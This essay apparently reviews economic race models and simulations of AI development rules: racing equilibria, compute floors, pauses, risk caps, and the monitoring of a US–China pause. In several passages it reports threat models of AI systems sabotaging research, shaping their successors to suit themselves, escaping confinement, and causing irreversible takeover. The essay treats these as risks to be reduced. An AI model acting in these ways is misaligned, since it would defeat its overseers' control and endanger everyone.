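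If a lab thinks it is safer than its rival, the terms no longer cancel. The lab gains an extra reason to go first, equal to the disaster cost *D* multiplied by the difference in safety, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose the lab in the example puts its own chance of safety at 80 percent and its rival's at 75. With a disaster cost of 100, the premium is 5, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the lab would launch even a commercially worthless AI. The people who most feared a catastrophe would therefore race hardest if they also trusted themselves most to avoid one.

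Tan proposes two remedies, sharing the prize and imposing legal liability for unsafe deployment. His formulas imply that the loser's share must be large. In the first example above, the suicide region disappears only when the loser gets about 49 percent of the value.

### When restraint pays

Other models in which a catastrophe would harm every player reach the opposite conclusion. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), as Tan summarises them, find that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because they model the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. The key difference is whether a player's restraint can change what its rival does.

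Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, published two models centred on that response within two months of each other. The first, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two firms that push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. Only the leader's progress creates danger, and the danger ends when both have stopped. Once its rival has stopped, a firm continues as long as the proportional increase in its profits from further progress exceeds the current chance of disaster. Beyond that point, it stops too. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past that point in any equilibrium, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

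Delay in detecting a stop weakens this reasoning. Let *r* be the discount rate, λ the yearly hazard of disaster, α the proportional gain in profit from a year of a firm's own progress, and β the loss from a year of its rival's. In the simplest version of the model, with the hazard constant and greater than α, racing forever can sustain itself if news of a stop takes longer on average than

$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}$$

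With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values (*r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25), this comes to 15 years. At those values, slow detection alone would hardly ever cause a race.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm fears that the other will never be willing to stop, and detection takes two years on average. With the same values, both firms are certain to race forever if each puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 9 percent. If that chance is between 9 and 17 percent, they may either race forever or stop. At 50 percent, two firms that are both willing to stop race forever with a probability of at most about 4 percent. Faster detection can backfire when trust is low. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at 8 percent, they can agree to stop together when detection takes longer than about 2.3 years. They can't when it takes between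 seven months and 2.3 years, because each would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping becomes possible again when detection takes less than seven months.

In this model, firms remove the danger by stopping. Fudenberg and Koh show that the rule for stopping changes if existing systems stay dangerous after firms stop, as they might if one could escape. The growth rate of the risk then restrains firms, so a high but steady risk cannot stop the race. A risk that is higher throughout even prolongs the race, because firms that expect to be destroyed anyway have little to lose.

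The second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and danger arises only while the leading firm is above the threshold. Let α and β now measure the effect of a unit of capability on profit. The outcome depends on an "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how dangerous a race starting from the threshold would be:

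- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, the firms may end up racing or pacing themselves.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, the equilibrium in which both always race disappears and the one with pacing remains.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case, in which both firms prefer mutual restraint but neither can bring it about by slowing down first. Each firm gets a payoff of 0.345 if both race and 0.40 if they pace together from a tie. A leader that slows down alone, against a rival that always races, gets 0.340.

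Secrecy makes restraint even harder in this middle range of danger. If rivals see a model only when its maker deploys it, a firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lasting lead before anyone responds. Pacing then holds only if the lag between development and deployment is short enough. Outside this range, pacing holds when the danger is very high and fails when it is low, whatever the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies as one way to shorten the lag.

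Information about rivals therefore helps restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but tends to harm it in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, so a firm that sees its rival cheat can punish it by speeding up. In the older model, teams choose their level of caution only once, so knowing more about a rival mostly shows a team how much caution to give up. Real companies adjust as they go, which favours the later model for decisions spread over months. The older model may fit better when a final sprint is too short for anyone to respond.

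### Four ways a policy can reverse

Taken together, the models suggest four routes by which a policy meant to reduce risk could raise it.

- The lead passes to a less careful rival, as in the two-lab example. Rivals might slow down somewhat too. In simulations by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, they do so only part of the way when one lab holds back, so its restraint achieves much less than a common rule.
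- Work moves to another country or out of sight. None of the race models described here includes a choice of location, but the two-lab arithmetic applies: moving matters if the new host is less careful. Secrecy has a formal argument behind it. A rule that delays release without limiting internal development lengthens the lag before rivals can see what a company has, and a longer lag makes restraint harder to sustain.
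- Firms rush before a deadline. These models don't include deadlines either, though Tan assumes a relation between time and safety that shows what a rush could cost. In his model, risk falls exponentially with the time spent on safety research. A system that would carry a 5 percent risk after 12 months of work would carry 22 percent after six. A law that froze all undeployed systems in six months' time could therefore make its first victims of the careful, by giving them a reason to launch early.
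- A thinner lead leaves less room for safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, slowing the leader has this effect even if it stays ahead, because its caution depends on the gap. Slowing the follower widens the gap, which is an argument for export controls. It holds only if the leader spends its larger lead on caution, as the model assumes.

Different rules can backfire by different routes. If officials can detect violations, a rule that binds all competitors closes the first route and leaves them nowhere more permissive to move. It can still cause a rush before it takes effect. A rule that slows all developers by the same proportion also narrows the absolute gap between them at any later date. Whether that makes them less cautious depends on whether the rule sets a minimum level of caution.

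### Is there a race?

All of these results depend on payoffs that the modeller chose. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the usual choice in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Supporters of racing treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that these supporters may overestimate the gains from winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If both points are right, the situation is closer to a coordination game, where racing is the best response only to a rival who races. Reassurance may then be enough to prevent a race, without the enforcement that a prisoner's dilemma would require, but a government that loudly declares a race can start one by convincing its rivals that they need to race too.

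The same two philosophers, with a third author, apply the point to the United States and China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They describe a narrative in Washington that a race is already under way. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall et al. judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Governments can hide and change their intentions, so this judgement is weak grounds for assuming that China would match American restraint. It is also a reason to doubt models that assume from the start that the rival is hostile.

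Some direct testimony comes from companies. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer it, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Both men were describing a coordination game, but neither answer committed them to anything, since nobody had offered them such a deal.

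### What the modellers measured and what they assumed

A few features of these race models have observable counterparts. The number of leading companies corresponds roughly to the number of teams, the gap between their best AI systems (six or seven weeks between OpenAI's and Anthropic's, for instance) to the size of the lead, and the time that finished systems stay unreleased to the lag before rivals see them. But none of these measurements is in the units that the race models use. For example, we can't tell from a benchmark gap how much caution a company would have to give up to close it.

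In these models, whether a rule helps depends on assumptions about how much companies mind losing to one another, how much speed they lose through caution, how likely each company's system is to cause a catastrophe, and how rivals would respond to a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh chose the values in their examples for illustration. Gan separates assumed inputs from fitted ones and says neither is an estimate of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk.

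Tan goes further and plots the present race inside the suicide region, without data to show where it belongs on the graph. His evidence that safety is giving way to speed consists of events such as OpenAI's decision to disband its Superalignment team in May 2024, which either racing or an internal dispute would explain.

In the two-lab example, whether a government should bind only its own developers depends on how the share of its chance of arriving first that the careful lab would lose compares with the share it could lose before the rule backfires. Officials could at least bound the first share by asking how many weeks compliance takes and comparing that with the current lead. The second depends on how much more dangerous the rival is, which nobody has measured for any pair of laboratories.

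## Simulations that compare domestic rules on one scenario

Race models with invented payoffs can show that a rule might backfire, but not how much time it would gain or how much risk it would remove. A few simulations estimate both, in months and percentages, for specific rules on American companies. They all start from the same scenario, a worked example in a blog post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

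### Four rules for American companies

All four rules in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) would cover models that companies use only internally, so they are meant to change when models are developed rather than when they are released.

The simplest rule is a temporary pause. Each company would have to spend all its compute on serving outside customers, leaving none for training better models. AI Futures sees this as a stopgap while officials prepare something more sustainable. The pause would not be quite complete, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and keep making existing models cheaper to run.

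Another rule sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because most research serves both. AI Futures therefore proposes that companies publish the code and results of nearly everything they run on the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would then be funding research that benefits its competitors. But companies may keep their production code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less useful. AI Futures would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

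A third option is a lag, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow development a lot if AI greatly speeds up AI research and hardly at all if it doesn't, so someone who doubts that runaway progress will happen would lose little by agreeing to it. The lag would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to suit itself.

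The last rule is a cap on assessed risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much existential risk each company was about to create, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent a month. AI Futures considers this the best of the four rules if officials can run it well, because a company could comply by making its systems safer as well as by slowing down. It is also the easiest to corrupt, because companies would press the assessors for low estimates, a hostile government could press them for high ones, and nobody could prove that a given estimate was biased.

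In AI Futures' example of the cap, a full-speed takeoff (from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything) lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. The cap cuts that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. With three leading companies, this comes to roughly 1 percent per company per month. These figures are consistent only if the takeoff still lasts about 18 months. At that monthly rate, the total risk reaches 42 percent after 18 months but about 60 percent after 30 months, the length of the takeoff if the government used a full year of delay.

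According to the proposals, China would not simply overtake the United States if American progress slowed, because Chinese progress would slow too. Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. AI Futures estimates that the American lead is four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. American companies could also use the time to improve their security, which is currently too weak to keep out a determined state.

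These numbers are guesses, and AI Futures presents them as guesses. Its staff spent "the better part of a week" on the proposals and call them tentative. They all want to slow AI development sharply once AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting the slowdown now would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral or only slightly good.

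### A takeoff measured in months

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned this example into a model that he uses in several working papers from November 2026. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) studies a developer with no rivals. His paper on the company race adds domestic competitors, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) adds a foreign follower. All three use the same four components.

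The first is compute, *K*, which doubles every six months regardless of the rules. At full speed, a company uses 50 percent of it for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers.

Capability, *F*, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. If *x* is the share of compute in capability research, then

$$\frac{dF}{dt}=\phi(F)\sqrt{xK}$$

The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the pace. *φ*(*F*) measures how much the company's own models help with research, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. Progress therefore accelerates, with capability taking about 15 months to reach the halfway mark and three more to cover the other half.

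Safety knowledge, *S*, grows every month. When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute, a month of it reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so giving safety research all the compute makes it only 2.7 times as fast.

The last piece is the hazard, *λ*, the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes:

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}$$

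Here *h* is the danger of having a system of a given capability for a month, and *k* is the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Moving slowly adds months of exposure to existing systems and leaves the total danger from advancing unchanged, since the developer still takes every step. So a slower pace reduces risk mainly by letting safety knowledge build up before the dangerous systems arrive. At full speed, the hazard climbs from 0.5 percent a month to a rate that would give a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within a month. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months.

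The model also shows why cutting research delays progress by less than one might expect. If a company holds its research share at *x*, it finishes after *T* months, where

$$2^{T/12}=1+\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{x}}\,\left(2^{18/12}-1\right)$$

Halving the compute share from 50 to 25 percent delays the finish from 18 months to 22.1. Pace scales with the square root of compute, so half the compute still gives 71 percent of the pace, and with a fixed stock of chips the takeoff would last 25.5 months. Growth in the stock shortens that by 3.4 months. Even cutting the share by nine tenths, to 5 percent, delays the finish by only about 15 months.

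This result depends on compute growing at the same rate under every rule. Gan points out that a company under a limit on its research share might buy more chips to recover the lost speed, which would shorten the delay. But investors might put less money into a company whose products improve slowly, which would lengthen the delay.

### Companies racing at home

With several companies, the model needs a reason for them to hurry. Gan asks how much danger a month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. If one rule binds everybody, companies that want to maximise their joint profits accept any month that lowers the total hazard by more than 0.25 percent, their monthly discount rate, *r*. A company racing against two others demands far more:

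$$\underbrace{N r}_{0.75\%}+\underbrace{\kappa\,(N-1)\,\pi}_{7.5\%}\approx 8.3\%$$

The first term is larger than *r* because each of the *N* companies counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The second term comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Here *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain, and *κ* measures how much arriving early improves a company's odds of winning it. In the baseline, a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

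In the simulation, three racing companies put half their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The best common rule for them cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of compute, which lengthens the takeoff to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47 percent.

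Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, and 39 percent if the companies already count all the danger they cause. The average is 65 percent. The order matters because the contest and the companies' failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects. If full-speed development carries a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent.

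Gan assumes that three companies race at a 50 percent research share and then chooses *κ* to produce that result, so none of this is evidence that a commercial prize drives real companies. The outcome is also very sensitive to the number of companies. With the same *κ*, two companies would spend 11 percent of their compute on research, and four would spend 95 percent. No value of *κ* produces the assumed share if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent. AI researchers' median risk estimates in surveys, 5 to 10 percent, are below that threshold, although those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff.

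Comparing one company's restraint with a common rule is more useful. If one company adopts the 0.06 percent share alone, its two rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent. Risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

Complete and immediate publication of capability research would work as well as the common rule. No company could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each company's research would also advance everyone's systems, so each would bear all the danger it added. But in practice, companies publish late and withhold much of their research, and foreign rivals can read what they do publish. For domestic rules, AI Futures proposes that companies publish only their safety research.

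A rule on safety alone loses part of its effect because companies respond to it. If a regulator makes all three put 25 percent of their compute into safety, they raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and risk falls to 54 percent. Had they kept to their old research share, it would have fallen to about 46. (The White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, does not slow the race in this model.)

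### Adding a foreign follower

The common rule that works best for three American companies fails once a foreign rival enters. At a research share of 0.06 percent, the rival overtakes them after about 14 months.

In Gan's two-country version, the follower starts six months behind. It does its own research, and diffusion from the leader closes 10.6 percent of the capability gap each month. The follower learns about safety half as fast as a leader moving at full speed, and it never slows down. Gan's baseline also assumes that the danger ends everywhere when the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because that country's AI can then stop any other AI from causing a disaster.

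The table gives the probability of a global catastrophe under each rule. The middle columns split it by whose AI causes the catastrophe, and the last column does not assume that the first arrival ends the danger.

| Rule for the leading country | Global risk | From leader | From follower | Global risk if the follower must also finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause, freed compute goes to safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
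| Compute floors: 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Safety floor: 25% safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| Compute floors: 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67% | 4% | 64% | 67% |
| 12-month pause, all compute goes to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| No rule (full-speed race) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Lag on models used for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
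| Cap on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |

The two pauses differ by 42 points, and the main difference is whether safety research continues. AI Futures' stopgap, which uses all compute to serve customers, is the weaker pause and also lets the follower take the lead for a time. The better pause uses up the whole lead, ending just as the follower catches up. Floors of 5 percent for research and 25 percent for safety, which match AI Futures' example, leave more risk but also more room for error. Even when the lead is smallest, the leader could stop for 4.5 months before the follower caught up.

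A government could also lengthen the pause by slowing the follower. Halving diffusion, as better security might do, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 and cuts the risk under the longest possible pause from 29 to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds only 1.3 months and cuts the risk to 24 percent. Gan does not model what either measure would cost or whether a government could carry it out.

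Diffusion matters this much because Gan sets its rate to match a guess by AI Futures that the follower trails by six months and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. To fit that guess, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of the follower's early progress. In a simpler version of the calculation, the figure would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. So the simulation can't confirm that slowing the United States would slow China, because that claim is one of its inputs.

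### Why the cap and the lag backfire

Without the follower, the cap lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent and the lag lowers it to 68 percent. When the follower is racing, both rules produce more risk than having no rule, because of when they slow the leader down.

A cap on monthly risk has no effect while systems are weak. In Gan's scenario, the leader runs at full speed for about 13 months, until the hazard reaches the cap, and then moves very slowly through the most dangerous part of the takeoff. Similarly, the lag makes little difference while models improve slowly, but using an old model is a large disadvantage at the end, when they improve fast.

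Late delay helps the leader itself only modestly. A one-month pause at the start makes all later development safer, and the weak systems of that time add little danger during the pause. By month 16, pausing does more harm than good, because the company already has a dangerous system and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

The follower makes this much worse, because diffusion moves it towards the leader's level. If the leader stops at the start, the follower is drawn only towards barely dangerous systems, but if the leader advances very slowly near the top, the follower reaches the most dangerous systems and then spends months there with less safety knowledge.

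The totals show how large this effect is. The world avoids catastrophe only if both countries do, so their chances of avoiding one multiply. Dividing Gan's global figures by those for the leader alone gives the follower's part:

$$\text{race: }\;0.25\times 0.80=0.20$$

$$\text{lag: }\;0.32\times 0.41\approx 0.13$$

$$\text{cap: }\;0.35\times 0.09\approx 0.03$$

The follower's chance of causing a disaster rises from about 20 percent in the race to about 60 percent under the lag and 90 percent under the cap. The leader's gain is ten points or less, far too little to offset this.

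This ranking is nearly the reverse of AI Futures' ranking. AI Futures prefers the cap and objects to fixed compute shares because they add most of the extra time early, when systems are weak. It wants the extra time to come later, when smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. Gan's baseline excludes this benefit by assuming that safety research is equally productive throughout.

Gan tests how much that matters by running the rules, without a follower, under ten assumptions about safety research and danger. Compute floors lower the risk in all ten, by 15 to 71 points, and so does a pause with safety research, by 21 to 68. The cap's effect ranges from lowering the risk by 74 points to raising it by 24, and the lag's from lowering it by 36 to raising it by 12. Late delay works well when safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, or when the danger continues after the takeoff.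 So the early rules are the safer choice, but AI Futures could be right about the cap if advanced AI turns out to be very good at safety research.

Gan's cap is also cruder than the one AI Futures proposes. He fixes it at about 1.6 percent per company per month, and companies comply by slowing down and moving the freed compute into safety research. AI Futures would loosen the cap if China sped up, and it expects companies to comply partly through safer designs and closer monitoring. The 97 percent figure therefore applies only to a cap that stays fixed as the follower catches up. The simulated lag is also longer than the proposal's, at 21 months instead of nine, because Gan sets most of the rules to use up a full year of delay.

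How a company meets a cap can matter more than the cap itself. Gan's cap, added up over three companies and 30 months, permits a total risk of up to 77 percent. A company could spend the first year only on safety research. Its compute would have quadrupled by then, so it could follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute and use the rest for more safety research. If the follower is ignored, this plan stays under the same monthly cap and leaves a total risk of only 2 percent. But the company would provide no service to customers for 30 months, which no business would accept unless forced to.

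### If the first arrival does not end the danger

Most of the good results in the table assume that the first country to finish makes everyone safe, which Gan calls an assumption rather than a finding. For it to hold, that country's AI must remain under its owners' control and be able to stop a rival superpower's AI from causing a catastrophe. A country with such a system would have enormous power over all the others, which matters for the value of the future even if nobody dies.

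Without that assumption, the follower has to complete its own takeoff with poor safety knowledge. The risk is then 94 percent instead of 29 percent with the leader's 12-month pause, and 86 percent instead of 41 percent with the floors with 5 percent research. The best rule in the table cuts the leader's research to 0.85 percent. Both countries then finish together after almost four years, which gives the follower more time to learn.

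The follower's safety research now matters more than which domestic rule the leader adopts. If the follower learned about safety as fast as a full-speed leader, the risk after the leader's pause would be 62 percent. If it kept its slower programme but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 47 percent. Under compute floors with 7.7 percent research, the same change cuts the risk from 90 to 35 percent. AI Futures wants companies to publish safety research because that makes the rule easier to enforce. If the danger outlasts the first arrival, publication may matter more because it lets rivals abroad use the research.

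### How much rests on one worked example

The estimates from AI Futures and Gan are not independent, because Gan took the 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent, the three companies and the year of catch-up time from the blog post. The 75 percent risk that his model gives at full speed is one of those inputs.

AI Futures expected the 40 percent from a cap on assessed risk, but Gan applies it to a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant, to calculate how fast safety research reduces danger. He acknowledges that this is an assumption. In the finished model, a cap gives 65 percent. If he had set the model so that a cap gave 40 percent, he would have needed a different rate of safety progress, and every risk figure in the table would have changed.

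That unmeasured rate matters more than any other input. If safety research achieved nothing, the floors that delay the takeoff by a year would raise the leader's risk by 5 points and the lag would raise it by 17, because slower development would only lengthen the exposure. A pause at the start would still lower it by 5 points, because the overhang of chips lets the company spend less time at each dangerous level afterwards. In Gan's model, the danger of each advance doesn't depend on how suddenly it comes. If a sudden jump is more dangerous than a gradual climb, as seems likely when people need time to notice problems, the overhang could instead increase the risk.

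The length of the takeoff is also uncertain. AI Futures' published forecasts have medians of 9 to 18 months, but they give a one-in-ten chance that the takeoff lasts longer than about 4 to 15 years, depending on the forecaster. When Gan doubles the length from 18 to 36 months, the risk in a race rises from 80 to 87 percent, and the risk under the best pause by the leader alone rises from 29 to 49 percent.

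The three papers have a single author. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and he reports checking the output himself. An error in the code could change the percentages. The arithmetic of arrival times is easy to redo by hand and is correct. The argument about early and late delay follows from two assumptions that a reader can judge without the code: more capable systems are more dangerous, and followers copy leaders.

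Real events could test the second of these fairly soon. If the leading American companies slowed down for several months and Chinese models kept improving at their old pace, that would mean diffusion is much weaker than 81 percent and the leader has less than a year to spend on any of these rules.

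## How long an international pause could hold

In Gan's simulations, a leader that stops alone has about a year before the follower catches up. If both countries stopped, neither would gain on the other and the pause could last much longer, but each would need to be confident that the other had stopped. The case for an international pause therefore depends on two independent claims: that a pause would lower the risk if it held, and that it would hold.

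### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed proposal is "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In its scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's view that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready.

Those ten years include two pauses. The two countries reach a deal in 2029, declare their chips and stop all new training runs while they negotiate the details. Training then resumes under a capability ceiling that both raise at the same rate. In 2035, when their systems match the best human experts, they stop again and use those systems for safety research until 2040, or longer if the research hasn't succeeded by then.

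Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives three reasons for not waiting much longer than that. Treaties between rivals tend to break down. A country that hid 1.5 percent of its chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade. And hardware keeps improving, so a university-sized cluster might eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. AI Futures still regards a complete, open-ended stop as a serious alternative. It thinks even a well-run stop could plausibly collapse within about a decade. But in passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, it advises people who think the deal would be stable to prefer the complete stop.

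The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants that longer stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop AI development on demand, and then use it for a halt that could last decades. MIRI has also drafted terms for an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, while people kept access to today's applications.

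The Sanders bill of September 2026 sets no date for ending its freeze on the most advanced AI work. It would be an American law, so at first only the leading country would pause. If Gan's assumed catch-up time is right, other countries would have to join within about a year.

Governments could build on existing unofficial talks. Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security studies, and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019. Their publications include three reports on terminology. A treaty would need agreed terminology, but the reports don't commit the Chinese or US government to anything.

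### What a pause would achieve if it held

Gan simulates a pause in which both countries stop improving their systems and continue safety research. A 12-month pause leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 80 percent in a full-speed race. This is only slightly lower than the 29 percent the leader could achieve by pausing alone, but a mutual pause can last longer. The risk falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36 months.

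Like Gan's other results, these figures depend on an unmeasured rate of safety progress and on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger everywhere. If it doesn't, the risk with the 24-month pause is 79 percent.

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose and others argued that a pause would backfire. One of their objections was that an overhang could make progress after a pause too fast to control.

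Tom Davidson makes this objection to Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A holds back software but lets the stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. AI Futures estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) about five times faster. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the added chips would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. In Gan's model, progress grows only with the square root of compute, so the explosion would take about five weeks in 2033 and under four days in 2040, still far too short for a government to react.

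The best reply is to restrict chips instead of software. *Additional research for Plan A* raises this option and notes that it would also be easier to enforce. A commenter on the Plan A announcement thinks heavy limits on chip supply could gain 15 to 30 years by themselves, and one of the scenario's authors called that variant competitive with the published plan. The drawback is that a hidden stock of chips of a given size would matter more if there were fewer legal chips. AI Futures lets the legal stock grow partly so that monitored projects outpace hidden ones, which can copy published algorithms but not chips.

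Two other replies are weaker. Chipmakers that expected a long pause would probably build fewer factories, which would reduce the overhang. Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by raising the limits in small steps when the pause ended and testing the systems at each step. But this gradual approach works only if the pause ends by agreement, and Davidson is worried about a pause that collapses.

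The risk that AI work would move to countries with laxer rules is a strong argument against a national pause but a much weaker one against a joint pause, because a laboratory that moved to a third country would still need advanced AI chips. The few companies that can design these chips and the few factories that can make them are nearly all in the United States, China or places closely tied to one of the two.

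The critics also feared that a pause would leave safety research without new models. Plan A addresses this by pausing late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't solve alignment (making AI systems reliably want what people intend), but that a huge number of fast, trustworthy AI researchers might solve it in a few years. A late pause is also risky, because the systems doing the research may be untrustworthy. For this reason, a pause near the end of the takeoff does more harm than good in Gan's model of a single developer. Plan A would confine the systems in guarded data centres with network links so slow that copying a model out would take decades. It is uncertain whether this would contain them, and Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent.

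So the objections do not show that a lasting pause would raise the risk. They do show that a pause that collapsed could leave the world worse off than no pause. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes the same point about a badly designed pause, which could use up political support and the leader's lead while chips piled up. How confident must one be that a pause will hold before it is worth trying? Let *r* be the risk without a pause, *s* the risk if the pause holds and *c* the risk if it collapses. Trying it lowers the risk when the chance *h* that it holds satisfies

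$$h>\frac{c-r}{c-s}$$

With Gan's risk estimates of 80 percent for the race and 7 percent for a 24-month pause, the pause is less risky if *h*, its chance of holding, exceeds 22 percent, even if a collapse made catastrophe certain. Someone who thinks the race is less dangerous needs more confidence that the pause will hold. For example, with invented risks of 20 percent for the race, 5 percent for a lasting pause and 40 percent for a collapse, the pause would need more than a 57 percent chance of holding.

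### What a country would gain by cheating

Gan uses a game between two governments to study whether a pause would hold. Each government decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. In his example, a country values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4, and would win half of that control in an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

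| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. Monitoring changes this because a country that catches its rival in time can restart its own programme. The cheat then gets only the race payoff. If *p* is the chance of catching it in time, cheating doesn't pay when

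$$p\times 1.0+(1-p)\times 3.2\le 2.5\;\Rightarrow\; p\ge\frac{0.7}{2.2}\approx 32\%$$

A one-in-three chance is enough because the cheat risks a large loss for a moderate gain. Suppose that inspectors discover a violation at an average rate of *m* per month and that the other country has *w* months in which a response would still help. Then

$$1-e^{-mw}\ge 0.32\;\Rightarrow\; m\ge\frac{0.383}{w}$$

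With a response window of 12 months, inspectors need a discovery rate, *m*, of 0.032 a month to deter cheating, or one discovery every 31 months on average. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and loses 27 for each unit of *m*, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. That maximum rate deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

Deterrence of this kind gives a government little protection if its rival cheats anyway. At the minimum rate of monitoring, a secret advance would succeed 68 percent of the time. Catching 90 percent of attempts within 12 months would take six times as much monitoring, and on Gan's figures it would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Even with enough monitoring, both countries would still race if each expected the other to advance.

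### Why the time to respond shrinks

A country can lose its response window without anyone breaking the agreement. During the pause, the capability gap stays fixed, but both countries keep adding chips. At Gan's assumed rate of growth, research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years has four times the research capacity it had on the first day to close the same gap.

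In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.74 after two. It falls by about half rather than by three quarters because much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, which extra chips do not speed up. The agreement needs a catch-up time of at least 6.9 months, so it stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when monitoring strict enough to deter cheating begins to cost more than the countries gain by cooperating.

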